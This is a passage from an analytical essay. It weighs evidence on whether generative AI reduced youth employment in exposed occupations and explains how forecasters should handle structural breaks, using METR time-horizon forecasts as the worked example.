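Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The control for interest rates is imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge. It is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which were mostly on industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

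Remote work could reduce youth hiring because new employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research finding that remote work weakens firms' incentive to hire young people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

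Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and classified workers as junior by their role, while the ADP study used payroll records and age. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job, though only for ADP's clients. Jobs that are hard to do from home, including exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist, provide a more direct test of whether remote work is responsible. Among these jobs, youth employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which remote work can't easily explain.

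A slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom is another possible explanation. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly. However, Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, judges that newer research comparing college majors strengthens the evidence for AI's role but doesn't rule out the slump.

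Education is the most serious alternative explanation. The estimate that controls for education, −9.1 points, is better if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as lost learning during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the estimate without that control, −17.9 points, is better.

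The evidence is mixed. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, youth employment has fallen regardless of AI exposure, or nearly so, which suggests a problem affecting graduates in general. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment has fallen in the most exposed and grown in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. With all three controls, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both no effect and the entire original gap.

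### A decline that began in 2020

Frank and colleagues (2026) report that AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT, and the ADP data also show an early divergence between the most and least exposed occupations. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did relatively well early in the pandemic, when many office jobs could move online. By mid-2020, their employment had gained about 13 points on that in the least exposed occupations, compared with 2018–19. It lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since fallen about 17 points further.

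Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic boom, it would have stopped in late 2022, when the relative position was back at its old level. But the decline continued for more than three years, which is a good argument that the boom can't explain the whole gap.

The decline is weaker evidence that something new began in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 28 months before the release, or 0.46 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or 0.40 points a month. Judging by these figures alone, the pace was about the same before and after. Perhaps AI took over as the cause just as the pandemic effect ended, but a single cause that began earlier and lasted longer would also fit.

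The charts can give a different impression because they set employment in every group to 1 in November 2022. The lines therefore have to meet in that month and spread out afterwards. They would meet in any month chosen as the base.

### Smaller effects in national data

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. This table compares the two sources for ages 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024. A negative number means the most exposed quintile grew less than the least exposed.

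| Sector | ADP | National survey | 95% interval for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The two sources agree closely on the white-collar industries but not on the country as a whole. The survey is an imperfect check because in 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected respondents' weights. Without the weights, the overall gap is −4.7 points, still far smaller than in the ADP data. The 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for all young Americans. Some of the jobs lost at ADP's clients may have moved to firms outside the sample.

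A Census Bureau study by Tucker (2026), based on employers' records, found a similar pattern by age and industry. This supports the direction of the ADP result but not its size.

The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for a wider effect and found none. Its researchers measured changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the jobs most at risk should have fallen, but the mix was broadly stable. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

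These findings don't contradict the ADP study, because a large change for young workers barely affects the overall mix of occupations. In the ADP sample, the share of young workers in exposed occupations fell from 57% to about 52%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so this drop is equivalent to moving about 0.5% of all its workers out of exposed occupations. The Yale result is good evidence against large effects across the economy, but it provides little evidence about small groups.

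A study of recent graduates is harder to reconcile with a large AI effect. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether it rose further that summer, when AI use at work might have become common enough to have a visible effect. They found no significant increase relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly that summer either.

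Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some evidence linking unemployment to remote work. Their data come from the household survey, which is too small to detect modest effects on graduates. The data also can't show whether graduates are settling for jobs they would once have turned down. But the results make a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely.

### France and Canada

French data show the same combination of less hiring and stable employment. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

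If a firm of 1,000 people hires 100 a year and loses 100, its size stays the same. It also stays the same if both numbers fall to 70. The existing staff may notice nothing, but the firm has 30 fewer openings a year for people who need a first job.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Firms may have offered some of these people temporary contracts instead, so the number of jobs lost may be smaller. Remote work is a possible confounder here too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and notes that jobs people can do from home tend to be easier to automate.

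The French findings matter because they come from a labor market with a different history of technology hiring. But France also went through the pandemic and rising interest rates, so the two countries' findings are only partly independent.

A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a weak market for young workers in general. In the ADP data, by contrast, youth employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

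### Are 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing?

A report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had stayed on its 2005 to 2019 path. Extending that path to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

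The gap therefore depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI or any other new influence. A small change in the assumed rate matters a lot after seven years. If the path starts from the actual level in 2019, the results are roughly:

| Assumed growth, compared with the report's trend | Jobs expected now | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points a year faster | 34.0 million | 2.1 million |
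| Same | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.25 points a year slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 0.5 points a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| 0.66 points a year slower | 31.9 million | None |

The choice of years can easily change the trend by this much. A line that starts in 2010, soon after the financial crisis, would probably be steeper than one that starts in 2005, because the recovery would count as normal growth. Labor force growth has also slowed recently, and the old trend is too high if fewer people are available to work.

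White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to the same report. This comparison is sturdier because it does not rely on a trend, and a general shortage of workers would not explain why only white-collar jobs declined. But it depends on the starting month. If firms overhired office workers during the pandemic boom, white-collar employment would have fallen somewhat from its peak even without AI. The researchers list overhiring and higher interest rates, along with AI, as possible causes.

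Researchers found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share barely changed across the whole economy. This fits the ADP findings, but 2021 and 2022 were unusually good years for hiring, so the average may be a high baseline.

### Break, date and cause

For young workers at ADP's clients, a structural break is very likely. Without controls, the gap is 17.9 points, about five times its standard error, so random differences between occupations can't explain it. The standard error doesn't account for shocks that hit all exposed occupations together, and one such shock, the pandemic, moved the gap by 13 points without generative AI playing a part. But that change reversed within about two years, while the later decline has continued for more than three. Outside the sample, a break is likely in white-collar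 industries, where the national survey shows a similar pattern, and uncertain for young workers as a whole.

The breakpoint could be anywhere from 2020 to 2024. The relative decline began in mid-2020, employment fell below its pre-pandemic position after November 2022, and young people's job starts in the household survey diverged only in 2024. ChatGPT was also released in November 2022, but this is probably a coincidence, since few firms could have changed their hiring plans within weeks.

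AI probably caused part of the gap, and it probably contributed more to the recent widening than to the start. By 2025 and 2026, the pandemic boom was long over and interest rates had passed their peak, while many more firms were using AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19%. This suggests that AI played a role, but those states may also have more technology firms and remote workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet determine the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is fair about the cause, but too cautious about the decline in youth hiring itself, which appears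 in several sources.

None of this reverses the wider link between automation and job growth. For every 100 young workers in the ADP sample in 2022, exposed occupations now have about 12 fewer young workers than if they had kept pace. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so this shortfall is at most 1.2% of the sample's employment, while the sample grew by 6.3%. The link may have reversed for young people in occupations where AI replaces tasks, much as it once did in individual industries such as textiles while total employment kept rising.

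A wider reversal would have to reach experienced workers, but employment in the exposed occupations has grown by about 10% among those aged 35 to 49. More than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI by early 2026, according to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*. They reported limited economic effects so far but expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

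## What should a forecaster do when an indicator signals a break?

An alarm raises the probability of a break, but how much depends on how common breaks are and how often the indicator is wrong. A forecaster should estimate that probability before deciding whether to prepare and which trend to extend.

### How likely is it that the alarm is true?

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a series has broken, and an indicator with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate signals a break. The chance that the alarm is true is easiest to work out with odds:

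odds after the alarm = odds before × (power / false alarm rate)

Before the signal, the odds of a break were 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16, so the signal raises the odds to 16 to 19, a probability of 46%. If a second indicator has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, a signal from it multiplies the odds by 16 again, raising the probability to 93%. If the second indicator doesn't signal, the probability falls to 15%.

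Indicators' errors are often correlated, though. Suppose that once the first indicator has signaled, the second also signals 90% of the time if the break is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. The second signal then multiplies the odds of a real break by only 1.5.

| Chance of a break beforehand | After one alarm | After two, independent errors | After two, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 20% |
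| 5% | 46% | 93% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 86% |

The main measures of AI capability are closer to the last column, because they rely heavily on the same kinds of coding and mathematics problems. Overlap between measures also matters for the large revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which came after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The most bullish forecaster had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of the forecasters expect it in 2027. Anthropic's capability index also showed a near-doubling, but METR had seen that index when it made its estimate, so the two don't count as separate alarms.

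A better second indicator would use different data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at how well AI does the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees give it. At an 80% success rate, Faisal reports, the time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, but weak evidence of a break, which is a change in growth rather than a low level. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, but four months is too short to show whether growth on real tasks has changed.

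### When is it worth acting?

If preparing costs C and averts a loss L when the break is real, preparing is worthwhile on average when

p > C/L

where p is the probability of a break. If preparing would avert only half the loss, the threshold doubles.

With the indicator above, p is 46% after an alarm and 1% after silence, so the indicator can change the decision only if C/L is between 1% and 46%. If C/L is lower, the forecaster should take the precaution even without an alarm. If it is higher, the forecaster needs stronger evidence than this indicator provides.

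The cost also determines how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose a labor ministry could take any of three steps, each of which would avert a loss of $100 million if a break had happened. The chance of a break is 5%, and the ministry can move the indicator's threshold up or down. Assuming normally distributed noise, these are the best settings:

| Step | Cost | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
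| Collect better data | $2 million | 19% | 95% |
| Design a retraining program | $10 million | 6% | 83% |
| Launch the program | $50 million | 0.8% | 52% |

The ministry should accept a false alarm rate of almost one in five for the cheapest step, and should accept missing nearly half of all breaks for the most expensive one.

The ministry could also wait for a second, independent indicator and act only if it also signaled a break. After one alarm at the original 5% setting, launching the $50 million program immediately would lose $4 million on average, while waiting for confirmation would gain $17 million, minus any cost of the delay. The ministry should not wait to take the $10 million step, because acting at once would gain $36 million and waiting would gain $33 million.

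These calculations work only if the false alarm rate is accurate, and it won't be if people choose the breakpoint after seeing the data. Anthropic's slope ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint, so someone could have cited the high figure to justify acting or the low one to justify not acting. A rule written in advance prevents this if it names the series, the method of choosing the breakpoint, the threshold, the dates of the checks and the action that follows.

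The rule should also cover changes in the measure. Two weeks after Cotra made the forecast discussed below, METR (2026) replaced its tasks, which raised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by about half an hour. Unless the forecaster had stated in the rule which version counted, people could have argued over the result.

### Which trend should the forecast extend?

The simplest approach is to weight the old and new trends by their probabilities. If the old trend leads to 110, the new one leads to 120 and the chance of a break is 46%, the forecast is 114.6. This minimizes the average squared error, but the forecast will probably miss by about 5 either way, so the forecaster should also give a range wide enough to include both trends.

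The new trend itself has to be estimated from whatever data have arrived since the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it can be better to include some older data too, even when everyone knows that a break has happened. Old data bias the estimate toward the old trend, but they also reduce the noise. Suppose a forecaster has 10 observations from after a shift in the average, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated average:

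| Size of shift | No old observations | 10 old observations | 90 old observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

A forecaster can mostly ignore a small break but should discard the pre-break data after a large one. Pre-break data are also more useful when there are few new observations or when the series was less noisy before the break.

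In practice, nobody knows the size of the break or its exact date. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of choosing the data, or estimation window, in 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break:

- When there was no break, using all the data was best. Averaging the forecasts from many windows, long and short, cost only 2% to 3% in accuracy.
- After a small break in the effect of a predictor, averaging across windows did best, because the date was too hard to estimate.
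- After a large one, it was better to estimate the date first. Using only the data after that date did well.
- When only the volatility changed, using all the data was generally best.

A method that calculated the ideal mix of old and new data usually did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the break. In series of 100 observations with a large break at observation 75, the average estimate put the break at observation 62.

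Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a window of at least two or three observations for each coefficient. A trend line has two coefficients, so a new trend in AI capability needs at least four to six models before it is worth fitting.

Another approach is intercept correction, which the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied. The forecaster adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast and doesn't have to estimate the new trend. If the last forecast was 3 too low, the next one goes up by 3. After a level shift of size c in a series with noise of standard deviation s, this changes the expected squared error from c² + s² to 2s², so it helps if the shift is larger than s. If there was no shift, it doubles the expected squared error, because the last error was only noise.

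When a break is uncertain, it makes sense to add only part of the latest error. If the probability of a break comes from other evidence, the best share is

pc² / (pc² + s²)

If p is 46%, the share is 65% when the shift is twice the size of the noise and 32% when the shift equals the noise.

When a trend's slope changes, the forecaster has to correct the growth rate as well as add the previous error to each forecast. If growth rises from 2 to 4 per period, forecasts from the old line will be too low by 2, then 4, then 6. Adding only the previous error leaves every forecast 2 too low.

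### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours. Her forecast fell between the two trends in METR's original paper, which had doubling times of 212 days over the long run and 118 days since 2024. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

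Cotra later calculated what each trend implied, starting from five hours on 1 January. Cotra noted that the starting date should have been 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. The table shows the results for both starting dates. Its last row averages the three trends on a logarithmic scale, which is a simple way to average across windows.

| Trend | From 1 January | From 24 November |
|---|---|---|
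| Long-run (212 days) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 (118 days) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only (3.5 months) | 54 hours | 68 hours |
| Average of the three | 34 hours | 41 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is about 40% of the way from 16 to 43. But a forecaster who gave the faster trend a 40% chance should have put the 80th percentile at 43 hours or more. If that trend held, the outcome would have about an even chance of exceeding its central forecast of 43 hours, so the overall chance of exceeding 43 hours would be at least about 20%. Cotra's range was therefore too narrow even for someone who doubted the speed-up.

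A forecaster had good reasons to give the faster trend a probability above 40%. Signs of a speed-up had appeared in both METR's data and the ECI. The two sources shared some errors, but by January a break was still more likely than not.

In November, METR used its new tasks to estimate the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. Averaging the three trends or extending the trend since 2024 would have come close, using only data available in January. Cotra concluded that using only the previous year's data would probably have been better than using the previous seven years'. That would have been more accurate than the actual forecast, though on these figures it would have overshot.

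The outcome is less certain than it looks because the year isn't over and, according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error would matter less if it affected the January and November figures equally, but those figures come from different tasks.

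### Did the revision go too far?

In March, after METR had put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

The measurement alone didn't justify such a large change. Starting from Opus 4.5's revised horizon, the long-run trend implied a horizon of 6.8 hours by Opus 4.6's release on 5 February, and the trend since 2024 implied 8.2 hours. Both are inside the very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6. A rough calculation suggests that the result favored the faster trend by no more than about 1.7 to 1, which would have raised a 40% probability of that trend to at most about 53%.

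Extending the 2025 trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 102 hours by the end of the year, very close to Cotra's new guess. Starting a trend from the latest point is a full intercept correction, which treats a noisy measurement as exact.

Cotra did have other evidence. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though both had flaws. This evidence was a good reason to abandon the 24-hour forecast, but it didn't show how far above 24 hours the new one should be. If the final figure is below about 49 hours, the January forecast will have been closer to it in doublings than the revision.

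Two other forecasters made a smaller change in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortening their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because of Opus 4.6. With a starting point of five hours in January, the shorter doubling times raise the year-end forecast from 23 hours to between 32 and 40. Changing the growth rate without giving much weight to the latest model worked better in this case.

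On the same day as the original 24-hour forecast, Cotra made a simpler forecast for the ECI, adding a year of growth at the faster rate of 15.5 points to the current record of 154 to get 169. The older rate of 8.3 points would have given 162. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, about what the faster trend implied with two months left. Cotra trusted the new trend in the ECI forecast but mostly discounted it in the 24-hour forecast, although much the same evidence supported it in both cases.
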